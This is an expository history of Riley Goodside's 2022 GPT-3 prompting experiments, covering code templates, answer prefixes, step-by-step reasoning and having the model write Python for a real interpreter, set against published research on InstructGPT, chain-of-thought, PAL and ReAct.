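# Riley Goodside's GPT-3 prompting demonstrations of 2022

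## GPT-3 in 2022 and how Goodside came to test it

Riley Goodside is a data scientist who became known in 2022 for Twitter threads about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. A typical thread showed a prompt, the text a user gives the model, and the model's response. Goodside did not work at an AI laboratory and used GPT-3 through the same public web page as other customers. Some of his prompts mixed code with English, some were a full page of instructions, and one had the model write code for a real interpreter. He posted most of them before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, when few people outside the field had used a language model.

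### How a language model continues a text

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. The largest version has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained it on hundreds of gigabytes of text, much of it from the web, only to predict the next token. Tokens are the chunks of text that the model reads and writes, about four characters long on average, as Goodside explained to the news site Semafor in 2023. To produce a paragraph, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one and adds it to the end of the text. The model then runs again on the lengthened text, processing the user's words and its own in the same way.

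The user controls the randomness of the draw with a setting called temperature. If the model gives a token the raw score *z*, the software makes its probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. A low *T* concentrates the probability on the few highest-scoring tokens, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely token. A stop sequence is a string that ends generation as soon as the model produces it. After answering one question in a list, a model will often write the next question too, and the user can prevent this by setting "Q:" as the stop sequence.

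A base model has had only this training. OpenAI acknowledged in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting web text is a different task from doing what a user wants. In its example, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It responded with more requests of the same kind, to explain gravity to a six-year-old, then relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is useless as a reply but quite sensible as a continuation, since the original request could easily come from a list of exercises.

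Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave further cases in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When they asked GPT-3 what a certain list did in a piece of code, it produced four lettered answer choices, as in a multiple-choice exam. They had picked the prompts to illustrate the problem, and they noted that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time. A base model can often do what the user wants, but a bare request doesn't show what kind of document it belongs to or who is writing it. Goodside remembered that older models might claim to be a student in Ohio when asked who they were.

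### Prompt writing before 2022

To get something useful from a base model, users therefore had to write a text whose natural continuation was the output they wanted. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen (2020) gave the fullest early account of how to do this. He experimented with the base model in OpenAI's beta programme from June 2020 and called the activity "prompt programming". He advised users to imagine that a person had already written the desired text, and to ask how it would begin. For example, to get a plain summary of a difficult passage, a user could write in the prompt that a second grader had asked what it meant.

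Gwern also wrote that sampling can prove that a model has some knowledge but not that it lacks it, because a bad answer may be due to the prompt. He disclosed that with GPT-2, the previous model, he had read 50 to 100 poems to find one worth using in one of his experiments. With GPT-3 and a well-adjusted prompt, about one in five was worth using, perhaps one in three.

OpenAI's researchers had instead mostly tested GPT-3 with few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the new case. Zero-shot prompting gives only an instruction. In OpenAI's tests, the zero-shot score was often less than half the score with many examples, and this was commonly taken to mean that the model learned the task from the examples in the prompt. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, disputed this interpretation. They tested French-to-English translation, where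 a handful of examples can hardly teach the language, and varied the wording of the prompt on two smaller versions of GPT-3, Babbage and Curie. The BLEU scores below measure overlap with a reference translation; higher is better.

| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples (rerun) | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, 10 examples (rerun) | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
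| The same labels, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Sentence introducing a "masterful French translator", no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, a prompt with just two labels and a colon beat ten examples in OpenAI's format. On Babbage it fell slightly short, but the sentence about the translator beat the ten examples on both models. Adding one example to the labelled prompt made it worse, because GPT-3 tended to treat the example as the start of a story and continue it. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples mainly tell the model which of its existing abilities to use. The evidence is thin, since it covers one task on two models, but the conclusion fits what they saw when zero-shot prompts failed. GPT-3 had often added another French sentence, or a row of underscores for a pupil to fill in, instead of attempting a translation.

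They therefore advised writing prompts that are inconsistent with unwanted continuations. One method was to use a "memetic proxy", a well-known person or stock situation that stands in for a long description of the desired answer. Another was to have GPT-3 write out its reasoning before answering, though this did not always work. In one of their examples, with f(x) = x·x, the model split f(f(3)) into steps but still got 27 instead of 81.

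### Instruction tuning

The other remedy was to change the model so that a plain request would be enough. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in three stages and named the result InstructGPT.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and OpenAI continued GPT-3's training on these demonstrations. The set held some 13,000 prompts. This stage is supervised fine-tuning.
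2. The contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which gives each output a score *r*. The training fits the scores so that the chance of a labeller preferring output A to output B is σ(*r*A − *r*B), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).
3. The fine-tuned model wrote responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the model towards responses with higher scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model of the first stage.

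This further training towards outputs that people are predicted to prefer is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model can be instruction-tuned without RLHF, since the first stage already trains it on examples of instructions followed well.

On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. When GPT-3 was given a few-shot prefix to help it follow instructions, labellers still preferred the larger InstructGPT 71% of the time.

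That last figure is weaker evidence about skilled prompting than it seems. To find the prefix, two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3, and the team chose the prefix that the reward model scored highest. They then used it for every task. Most of the test prompts also came from people writing for earlier InstructGPT models, which the researchers thought probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 itself, and the preference for InstructGPT held. Instruction tuning therefore clearly beat GPT-3 as people ordinarily used it, but the experiment did not compare it with GPT-3 given a prompt carefully made for one task, the kind Gwern wrote.

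OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach through prompts alone. The training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of GPT-3's original training, which left little room for teaching new skills. InstructGPT could still accept a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It also did worse when an instruction contained several explicit constraints.

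### The model in the threads

In January 2022, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default in its API, the paid service through which customers reach its models. The announcement presented RLHF as the method behind InstructGPT, and only a footnote added that the versions customers could use had a "similar but slightly different training method". Most of Goodside's surviving threads from that year use a later InstructGPT model, text-davinci-002, which people assumed was also produced by RLHF.

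OpenAI explained the difference in new documentation in late November 2022. It had trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME, which was supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for quality. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, retracted an earlier claim that the model was a product of RLHF. OpenAI's 2023 model table, reproduced that year in *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4*, also describes the model as trained with supervised fine-tuning "instead of reinforcement learning". OpenAI used RLHF for the model's successor, text-davinci-003.

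OpenAI did not use a reward model to train text-davinci-002 itself, and the 85% figure belongs to a different model. Human ratings did shape text-davinci-002, because OpenAI used them to choose which outputs went into its training data. Those outputs came from all of OpenAI's models, possibly including some trained with reinforcement learning.

It also had a different origin from the original GPT-3. OpenAI built it on code-davinci-002, a base model trained on both text and code, and later grouped the two under the name GPT-3.5. Outsiders did not know this for most of 2022, so Goodside and everyone else wrote "GPT-3". (The similarly named davinci-002 is a different base model, which OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes as a replacement for the original GPT-3.) In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI gave developers until 4 January 2024 to move off text-davinci-002, so the public can no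 longer rerun the 2022 prompts on it.

### The Playground

Most people who tried GPT-3 without programming did so in the Playground, a web page that OpenAI ran for its customers. In June 2022, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) published a guide to it, *How to use the GPT-3 language model*, after a Twitter poll in which the most common reason for not having tried GPT-3 was not knowing how. A new account came with $18 of free credit, and a query cost a few cents. The page had one large text box, with a panel of settings at the side. The user typed into the box and pressed Submit, and GPT-3's text appeared directly after the user's, on a green background.

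The user could then type more anywhere in the text and press Submit again. The interface added very little to the token-by-token loop, and the user and the model wrote in the same document. Without the green highlighting, readers often couldn't have told the user's text from the model's, so Goodside's threads, which were screenshots of the Playground, depended on it. According to the caption to one of his prompts from October 2022, which Willison quoted on his blog, the commands in green came from the model and the results without green had been pasted in.

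### Goodside's route to the threads

Goodside had spent most of his career as a data scientist, including at the dating companies OkCupid and Grindr. He first used a language model in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that had a version running on GPT-3. Players found that they could raise their score by typing a request for 20,000 points. After leaving Grindr, he took a sabbatical to catch up on the field, as he recalled in Interconnects' *Interviewing Riley Goodside on the science of prompting*. He had thought language models were good mainly for imitating styles, but Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, changed his mind because so much of the code he had written for work was routine. He looked for advice on prompting and found little beyond screenshots of funny outputs. He started an extension for a code editor, never released it, and gradually began posting prompts on Twitter.

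Goodside also had a practical motive. In a 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *From Poetry to Programming*, he said that his posting was partly a campaign to get hired in the AI industry, and it worked. According to the same podcast, he spent most of 2022 publishing what he found in text-davinci-002.

Prompting GPT-3 was fiddly in ways that users of later chatbots never see. Output grew repetitive unless the user adjusted the repetition penalties, and a stray space at the end of a prompt could spoil the answer because it split the text into tokens in a way that was rare in the training data. GPT-3 would also make up answers to unanswerable questions unless the user stated in the prompt that "I don't know" was allowed. Gwern had recommended much the same precaution in 2020.

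So there was more to read than Goodside remembered. Gwern's pages were long and detailed, and Reynolds and McDonell had already remarked that most of the know-how was spread over blogs and social media. Their paper is listed among the resources for a later interview with him, TWIML AI's *Mental Models for Advanced ChatGPT Prompting with Riley Goodside* (2023), though we can't tell from this when he read it. His complaint is stronger if it was about the newer models. Gwern, Reynolds and McDonell had worked with GPT-3 before instruction tuning became the default, and much of their technique was disguising a request as the opening of some other document. With text-davinci-002, users could simply ask, and how much they could ask for at once was still largely unexplored.

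## Controlling the form of the answer: templates, long instructions and answer openings

A plain request to text-davinci-002 didn't specify the form of the answer. When asked for code, for example, the model might add unwanted explanations or use function names that didn't fit the user's other files. Several of Goodside's threads from August to October 2022 are about specifying the form in the prompt.

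### Templates

On 17 August 2022, Goodside (2022) began a thread on a way to have GPT-3 write complete programs. The user writes a template that gives the fixed parts of the program verbatim and describes the rest in English. Goodside called the method "novel(?)" and said it generalised a "format trick" he had learned from Boris Power of OpenAI.

Goodside compared his templates to f-strings in the programming language Python. An f-string is text containing code in curly brackets, which Python replaces with the code's result, so `f"Total: {2 + 3}"` becomes "Total: 5". Goodside's templates reverse this by putting English inside code, and the language model fills each gap.

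Willison described the gaps as "$$areas like this$$". The following template is an invented example with the same markers, not one of Goodside's.

```
Write out the Python program below in full. Replace each
description between $$ signs with code.

import $$module for reading CSV files$$

def total_sales(path, region):
    """Return the sum of the "amount" column for one region."""
    $$open the file, add up the matching rows, return the total$$

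print(total_sales("sales.csv", $$a region in northern Europe$$))
```

A suitable output would be:

```
import csv

def total_sales(path, region):
    """Return the sum of the "amount" column for one region."""
    total = 0
    with open(path, newline="") as f:
        for row in csv.DictReader(f):
            if row["region"] == region:
                total += float(row["amount"])
    return total

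print(total_sales("sales.csv", "Scandinavia"))
```

Since the model only continues the text, it has to copy out the fixed lines as well as fill the gaps. This is probably why the method works, because when the model gets to the body of the function, it has just written the function's name, its inputs and a description of its purpose, and code that fits them is far more likely than code that doesn't. Reynolds and McDonell had advised writing prompts that rule out unwanted continuations, and a template rules out nearly all of them. The model still has to fill in whatever the user leaves out. Here its code depends on the file having a column called "region", which the template never mentions.

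Goodside's thread has ten examples. He wrote that the first was a single output at temperature 0 and was not cherry-picked. The second was a function to find the lowest Fibonacci number above *n* that reads the same backwards. In the third, he specified the libraries and class structure for a game of Tic-tac-toe, and GPT-3 wrote the game. His prompt included the sentence "Implement all functions completely." Without that sentence, GPT-3 tended to leave a function empty except for the comment "TODO: Implement this" when the output was long and the directions were very general. Programmers often leave such comments in real code, so they are a likely continuation.

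In Examples 4 and 5, Goodside asked for several files at once. In Example 4, GPT-3 wrote sample data as a CSV file (a plain-text table) and related Python code. The data records, Python and web page in Example 5 had to agree with each other. Putting them all in one output helped because the earlier parts were already in the text when the model wrote the later ones.

The template in Example 6 was for a script that makes up artificial data. It imported a function called `synthetic_name.get_name()`, which was "entirely imaginary", and GPT-3's code used the function as Goodside intended. The name alone was enough to indicate what the function should do. (The script could not have run, of course, until someone wrote the function.)

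The other four examples were shorter. In Example 7, GPT-3 wrote code that calls OpenAI's API, and in Example 9 it solved a puzzle in which a program has to make given statements true. Example 10 produced the same program in Python and R from one template. Goodside thought this could conceivably work better than translating finished code, because both versions came from a summary of the program's purpose. In Example 8, GPT-3 used a short description to write an algorithm that sorts items into a fixed number of groups. Goodside said there that he found templates useful when he knew exactly what he wanted but had forgotten the names of the imports. He advised trusting the model only to translate idioms and syntax.

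One reader replied that the method probably worked because this was an interview-type question, with many examples for the model to learn from, and that GPT-3 seemed to have more trouble with code less like computer science coursework, even when the task was simple. The objection fits the Fibonacci puzzle and Tic-tac-toe, which are stock exercises. It fits Example 6 less well, because Goodside had just made up the function, and Example 5, because linked files are not a typical interview question. But each piece of those programs was routine. The thread is good evidence that GPT-3 could assemble familiar pieces to someone else's plan, but weak evidence that it could solve an unfamiliar problem. Goodside's advice about idioms and syntax suggests that he held a similar view.

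He included Playground links for six of the ten examples, so readers at the time could try those prompts. On 20 August, Willison linked to a write-up of the method on his blog under the title "A new way to use GPT-3 to generate code (and everything else)". He called the pattern "really clever" and Goodside his favourite person to follow for GPT-3 tips. He was impressed that the model could fill gaps of different kinds and combine the results into a complete source file.

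### Page-long instructions

Goodside told Semafor that he had been curious how long a prompt could be before GPT-3 stopped following it. OpenAI had trained the model to follow short requests, such as one for ten ideas for an ice cream shop. He wrote a full page of instructions, with a series of steps for the model to carry out in one output. It followed many of these prompts but made mistakes on others, and he said it helped to have a feel for what the model could and couldn't do.

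He asked a member of OpenAI's technical staff whether they had expected this. As he recalled, the staff member said they hadn't, but that they had trained the model on many shorter examples and "it got the gist". Goodside took this as his first clue that an ordinary user could discover something the developers didn't know.

This is a second-hand recollection from 2023, with no success rate. It is compatible with Ouyang and colleagues' finding that InstructGPT did worse when an instruction contained several explicit constraints, since a model can follow most of a page of instructions and still miss a step. According to the same interview, a model asked for ten examples of something sometimes gave nine or eleven, and models were "terrible" at keeping track of a stack of coloured plates while the user described adding more at various positions. A long instruction that depended on counting or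 on positions would therefore often go wrong, however clearly the user wrote it.

OpenAI's advice has since moved away from listing steps. In its 2026 guidance for the model GPT-5.5, OpenAI tells users to describe the outcome, the criteria for success and the shape of the output, and to avoid step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters". Such a prompt can still be a page long.

### Leading the answer

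In the Playground, the user could also write the first words of the answer (an answer prefix). Goodside's thread of 9 September 2022 used one to make GPT-3 explain sorting algorithms in the style of Geoffrey Chaucer. He opened the answer with a version of "Let's think step-by-step" worded as verbosely as possible to demonstrate the style. He then added the first three words of the next paragraph to show that the style should continue, and GPT-3 wrote the rest. The same method worked for the style of a pirate.

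Goodside called this "leading the answer" and described it as filtering the possible answers down to a better subset. He advised, "If you know how a good answer begins, include it." In his other example, the user ends the prompt with three backticks, which open a code block in Markdown, so the model goes straight to the code.

"Filtering" is an accurate description. Let *x* be the request, *a* the opening and *y* a complete answer. The model assigns each answer a probability P(*y* | *x*), the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Once the user has written *a*, this becomes

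P(*y* | *x*, *a*) = P(*y* | *x*) / P(*a* | *x*) if *y* begins with *a*, and 0 otherwise.

The answers that begin with *a* keep their relative probabilities, and the rest are excluded. With a natural opening, a user could get the same effect by drawing many answers and discarding those that start differently. With a page of mock Chaucer, P(*a* | *x*) is so small that this would practically never work, so the user has to write the opening. Whether the remaining answers are better depends on whether good answers begin with *a*, which the formula doesn't determine.

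In a reply about his thread of algorithm explanations written in a set style, Goodside agreed that "the correctness of the explanations suffers from being in this form". He had used text-davinci-002 at temperature 0, without cherry-picking, to show that the style was reliable, so the thread supports a claim about style only. For serious use, he recommended a higher temperature and choosing the best of several outputs.

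### Step-by-step reasoning in unusual forms

The phrase that Goodside translated for Chaucer, "Let's think step by step", came from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, published in May 2022. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested beginning the model's answer with this phrase. After the model had written out its reasoning, they added a second phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the number that followed. They mainly used text-davinci-002 at temperature 0.

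Adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder school problems of GSM8K. Prompts with eight solved examples but no reasoning reached only 33.8% and 15.6%. Prompts with eight examples that included the reasoning did better than the phrase, at 93.0% and 48.7%, but those examples had to be written by hand. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the phrase lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

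Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 openings on MultiArith:

| Opening of the answer | Type | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | instructive | 78.7 |
| First, | instructive | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | instructive | 74.5 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | instructive | 72.2 |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | instructive | 70.8 |
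| Let's think like a detective step by step. | instructive | 70.3 |
| Let's think | instructive | 57.5 |
| Before we dive into the answer, | instructive | 55.7 |
| The answer is after the proof. | instructive | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | misleading | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | misleading | 18.7 |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | misleading | 16.7 |
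| By using the fact that the earth is round, | misleading | 9.3 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | irrelevant | 17.5 |
| Abrakadabra! | irrelevant | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | irrelevant | 13.1 |
| (no opening) | | 17.7 |

The word "First," works almost as well as the best opening, although it doesn't mention thinking. It seems to help because it makes the answer start with a step instead of a result. The model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a problem with several steps is hard to solve in the one token where the answer has to appear. If the model writes out the steps, each intermediate result becomes part of the text and the next step can use it.

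Goodside took up this comparison in a thread on 17 October 2022, noting that the dozen or so wordings were all just ways to start a sentence and asking what else there was to try. He suggested whole kinds of document. GPT-3 answered questions that require several linked facts by writing a git diff (a listing of the lines changed between two versions of a file), a Python module, a chat log and Batman fan fiction. He also mentioned versions in Middle English, in pirate speak and in the voice of Jar-Jar Binks from *Star Wars*. The Jar-Jar dialect improved when the prefix used "meesa" correctly.

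Goodside makes a fair point in the thread that researchers had tried few of the possible openings, since an opening can set the genre of the reasoning as well as its first sentence. But he reported no scores for these forms. The closest measurement is for the detective opening in the table, which scored 8.4 points lower than the plain phrase. This is consistent with what he had conceded about Chaucer.

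The idea of drawing out reasoning was older than this work. Kojima and colleagues credited the wording about splitting the problem into steps to Reynolds and McDonell, who had published it without testing it systematically. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists several examples from 2020. One user found it helpful to have GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses. In some of the earliest examples, AI Dungeon players on the forum 4chan got the model to work through problems by talking to fictional characters, including a wise wolf called Holo.

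*You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a forum post from the same period, split the task of adding up a list into questions about its first item and the rest. In one exchange the model wrote that it couldn't find the "tail" of a list, then defined the word and got the answer right. Kojima and colleagues' main contribution was to show that one fixed phrase improved results across many tasks, and to measure the improvement.

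### Plain requests and later models

ChatGPT's chat window did not let the user write the start of the answer. On 30 November 2022, the day of its release, Goodside posted a scene it had written in the style of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, in which Jerry has to learn bubble sort, a simple sorting algorithm. He called the style and coherence impressive "for a zero-shot", and told a reader who had trouble with the prompt that it seemed to produce scripts reliably. Many readers found the scene unfunny, and he regretted not labelling it as *Seinfeld* without jokes. He wrote that the model was not good at spontaneity or surprises.

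A few hours later, on 1 December 2022, Goodside posted an example in which he had ChatGPT explain the worst case for bubble sort, with code, as a gangster from a 1940s film. Bubble sort swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, so the worst case is a list in reverse order, which takes ten swaps for five items. A reader pointed out that ChatGPT's list was not in reverse order. Another noticed that the comments in the code weren't in gangster style. Goodside replied that the first comment did contain "ain't", but that ChatGPT followed the convention of formal comments once the actual code began.

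So naming a style was now enough to produce it, at least for styles as familiar as these. The comparison with September is imperfect, because Middle English is harder than film slang and the Chaucer thread doesn't describe an attempt without the opening. The trade-off with correctness may also have remained, although a single wrong list can't show that the gangster style caused the error.

The step-by-step phrase stayed somewhat useful for longer. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, used it as an answer prefix on GSM8K with three small models from 2024. It raised Llama-3.1-8B from 67.3% to 81.4%, but Qwen2.5-7B only from 88.6% to 90.9% and Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, from 83.8% to 86.1%. In an example chosen to show the difference, Llama without the prefix began with a wrong answer of 16 litres, worked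 its way to the correct 15, and then reasoned its way back to the wrong answer. Mathstral wrote out the steps first without being prompted, which leaves less room for the phrase to improve its answers.

Results for larger models are mixed. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that the phrase made no real difference to GPT-4.1 on GSM8K (86.8% without it, 87.0% with it). With the phrase, the model's score fell from 80.3% to 67.7% on algebra questions and rose from 79.4% to 87.2% on science questions. Their software looked for the first thing in the output that resembled an answer, so some of these changes may be due to the scoring. They also found that giving a model an unconventional role lowered its accuracy, as Goodside's Chaucer example would suggest.

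Developers now train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) tested one such model, Grok-4.1, on 39 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Given only the problem, it solved 21, 23, 23 and 20 of them at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. With "Solve this step by step" in front, it solved 21, 21, 20 and 23. Salah and Muneer concluded that the best prompt depends on the temperature, but with one attempt per problem, differences of two or three problems could easily be chance. Switching on the model's built-in reasoning had a far larger effect, raising accuracy over both prompts from 9.0% to 53.8% at temperature 0. In *Reasoning best practices*, OpenAI advises users of its reasoning models to leave the phrase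 out because it is unnecessary and can make answers worse.

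## "You are GPT-3": having the model write code for a real interpreter

Templates and answer openings changed the form of GPT-3's output, but they couldn't fix its weaknesses, such as exact arithmetic with large numbers. On 10 September 2022, the day after the Chaucer thread, Goodside posted a prompt that began "You are GPT-3, and you can't do math". It had the model write Python code for any hard calculation. Goodside ran the code in a Python REPL, an interactive session that runs each line of code and prints the result.

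### The prompt of 10 September

The archived thread has lost its screenshots, but most of the prompt survives in LangChain, a library of code for building programs around language models. LangChain's documentation page *LLM Math* prints a customised version. LangChain probably got the wording from another programmer's adaptation, so it may differ from Goodside's in places.

The prompt begins by describing the model's role and weaknesses. According to the prompt, GPT-3 can do basic maths and has an impressive memory, but it can't do calculations that a person couldn't do in their head, and it has an "annoying tendency to just make up highly specific, but wrong, answers". The prompt then gives the remedy, "we hooked you up to a Python 3 kernel", which is a process that runs code. It also sets out a template with gaps described in English, as in Goodside's August thread. The gaps are for the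 question, code that prints what the model needs to know, the code's output, and the answer. Questions that don't need a hard calculation have a shorter template with only a question and an answer.

With two templates, the model has to decide which kind of question it has been given. The description of its weaknesses is therefore useful as well as funny, because it tells the model where to draw the line. LangChain's copy includes one sum worked all the way through:

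| Text | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| `Question: What is 37593 * 67?` | The user |
| `print(37593 * 67)`, in a block labelled `python` | GPT-3 |
| `2518731`, in a block labelled `output` | Python, through the user |
| `Answer: 2518731` | GPT-3 |

Goodside did the third step by hand. He copied the code from the Playground, ran it, pasted the result back and had GPT-3 continue. When a reader asked whether GPT-3 was using Python itself, he explained this and added that the model could try to predict the results, "but it would be wrong". He wanted it to recognise what it couldn't do and use tools, as people do.

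The Playground highlighted the model's text in green, but a bug left the "4" in "Answer: 4" unhighlighted in Goodside's last screenshot, so he had to point out that GPT-3 had written it too.

LangChain's copy is a one-shot prompt because the worked sum comes before the user's question, whereas Goodside called his original prompt zero-shot. The sum was probably the first question he asked, and whoever adapted the prompt left the finished exchange in as an example.

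The method also worked with other tools. One reply in the thread suggested having GPT-3 search Wikipedia for a keyword, giving the article and a question to a second instance of the model, and pasting back its answer. Goodside replied that he had written a quick demo of something similar with Google results. In the prompt, he told GPT-3 that it was now the future and that it must find out whether the singer Harry Styles was single. Calculation can't answer that question, and a model's training data can easily be out of date on it.

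### The IPython version

On 17 October, Goodside posted a longer prompt that also began "You are GPT-3". According to the caption, it was for question-answering with accurate arithmetic, string operations (such as reversing a word) and Wikipedia lookup. He replaced the September template with the format of IPython, an interactive Python shell that numbers each command and its result. Willison called it a "genius piece of prompt design".

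The following session is an invented example of the format:

```
In [1]: math.factorial(20)
NameError: name 'math' is not defined

In [2]: import math

In [3]: math.factorial(20)
Out[3]: 2432902008176640000
```

GPT-3 would write the commands, and IPython would produce the error message and the final number. In the transcripts a language model has learned from, results follow commands, so if nothing stopped it, the model would write a plausible number after `Out[3]:` and continue. Goodside prevented this by making "Out[" a stop sequence, so that he could paste in the real result.

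IPython puts the `Out` label before the value of an expression but not before text that the code prints, so after a `print` command, the model could still have made up the printed text without triggering the stop.

Goodside took the idea behind the format from Reynolds and McDonell's "memetic proxies". They had suggested that, for a moral question, a user could ask Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand instead of listing the criteria for a good answer. Their other example was a user who wanted thorough, simple explanations and to be told about mistakes. If the prompt only lists these wishes, GPT-3 may write a comic dialogue in which the user is always wrong and the other speaker grows increasingly exasperated. A conversation between a teacher and a student already implies the desired behaviour and is more likely to keep to it.

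Goodside used a kind of document as a memetic proxy. The word "IPython" stands in for many conventions that would be tedious to list, including how commands and results alternate and what a programmer does after an error. In one of his examples, GPT-3 used Python's `math` module but omitted the line `import math`. Python returned an error, and once the error was in the text, the model corrected its code. A memetic proxy should have this effect, since real IPython sessions often contain errors followed by corrections. But this is only one case, and an error message that names the missing module might have led to the same correction in any format.

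Goodside acknowledged that the October prompt was easy to stump and that he had mildly cherry-picked the examples. He also thought the prompt had too many silent conditions, presumably meaning choices that the model had to make without writing out its reasoning. The September prompt had a simpler form of this, because the model had to judge a question's difficulty before it wrote anything.

He had already warned readers in September not to try the method outside a security sandbox, an isolated environment where code can't damage the rest of the system. He wrote that the prompt would "gladly delete your hard drive if asked". As long as users pasted each command by hand, they could at least read it first.

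### What was new

A reader of the September thread had seen something similar, using JavaScript, on the message boards of the research group EleutherAI a few months earlier. Goodside agreed that the idea wasn't new. He thought the only new part might be getting the behaviour with a zero-shot instruction instead of fine-tuning.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., October 2021) is one published precedent for this approach. It describes a model trained on solutions in which special brackets marked the calculations. When the model wrote a marked calculation, software evaluated it in Python and replaced the model's own result.

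Two months later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) presented a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and follow links by writing commands. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. OpenAI had trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the same browser because, according to the paper, a model trained only on ordinary text "does not know the format of valid commands".

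Goodside's prompt avoided this difficulty by stating the format in the text. His task was easier, because his commands were ordinary Python, which GPT-3 had seen in training, while OpenAI had made up the browser commands. Besides the format, the demonstrations taught WebGPT how to find good sources and write an answer from them.

The best-known papers on prompting models to use tools came out just after the September thread. In October, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had Google's PaLM model alternate between a written thought, an action such as a Wikipedia search, and an observation, which was the text the search returned. The model learned the format from worked examples in the prompt, six for one set of questions and three for another. On FEVER, which tests the checking of factual claims, ReAct scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for written reasoning without a tool. On HotpotQA, where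 questions require facts from several articles, it did slightly worse (27.4% against 29.4%).

Yao and colleagues checked 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from each method and found different kinds of errors. Made-up facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without Wikipedia and none of the failures with ReAct, which could search it. But ReAct made more reasoning errors, often by repeating the same thoughts and actions in a loop, and 23% of its failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.

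*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, November 2022) came closest to Goodside's September prompt. It tests a method in which the model answers a word problem by writing a Python program, and an interpreter runs it. Most of the tests used code-davinci-002, the base model behind text-davinci-002. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and on a harder version that replaces one number in each problem with a random one of up to seven digits.

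| Method | GSM8K | With large numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.7 | 5.0 |
| Reasoning in English | 65.6 | 23.1 |
| Python, with the model predicting the result | 23.2 | not reported |
| Python, with an interpreter running the code (PAL) | 72.0 | 61.2 |

The third row is the best available test of Goodside's remark that the model's own predictions would be wrong. When the model had to work out what its program would print, writing code was little better than answering directly. The gain came from running the program in an interpreter, and the advantage over reasoning in English was far greater with large numbers. Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of English solutions, each pair covering the same problem with small and large numbers. In 16 pairs the reasoning was nearly identical, so the model had usually understood the problem but got the arithmetic wrong.

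PAL also outperformed English reasoning with text-davinci-002, but underperformed it with the older text-davinci-001, which was weaker at code. So Goodside was trying this at about the time OpenAI's general-purpose models became good enough at programming for it to help.

All the PAL prompts contained worked examples. Shortly afterwards, in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested a similar method with and without examples. They found an average gain of about 12% over reasoning in English across eight sets of mathematical and financial questions.

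Goodside's modest claim therefore holds up fairly well. He published a zero-shot prompt for using an interpreter about two months before researchers reported measurements of one. He may not have been the first to try this, since someone on a message board could have done it earlier and left little trace. There is also no sign that the researchers got the idea from him. Gao and colleagues discuss earlier work with calculators and generated code at some length, all of it from academic papers.

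### From pasting by hand to automatic tools

On 12 September, two days after the thread, the AI researcher Sergey Karayev posted a version of the prompt in which a program ran GPT-3's code in a cloud Python interpreter and showed the user the result. He thanked Goodside and Amjad Masad, the head of the coding platform Replit, "for the idea and repl". The Decoder's *AI researchers push GPT-3's boundaries with Python* reported that Karayev's version could also request data from other services, such as current stock prices. Another user had GPT-3 draw a sphere.

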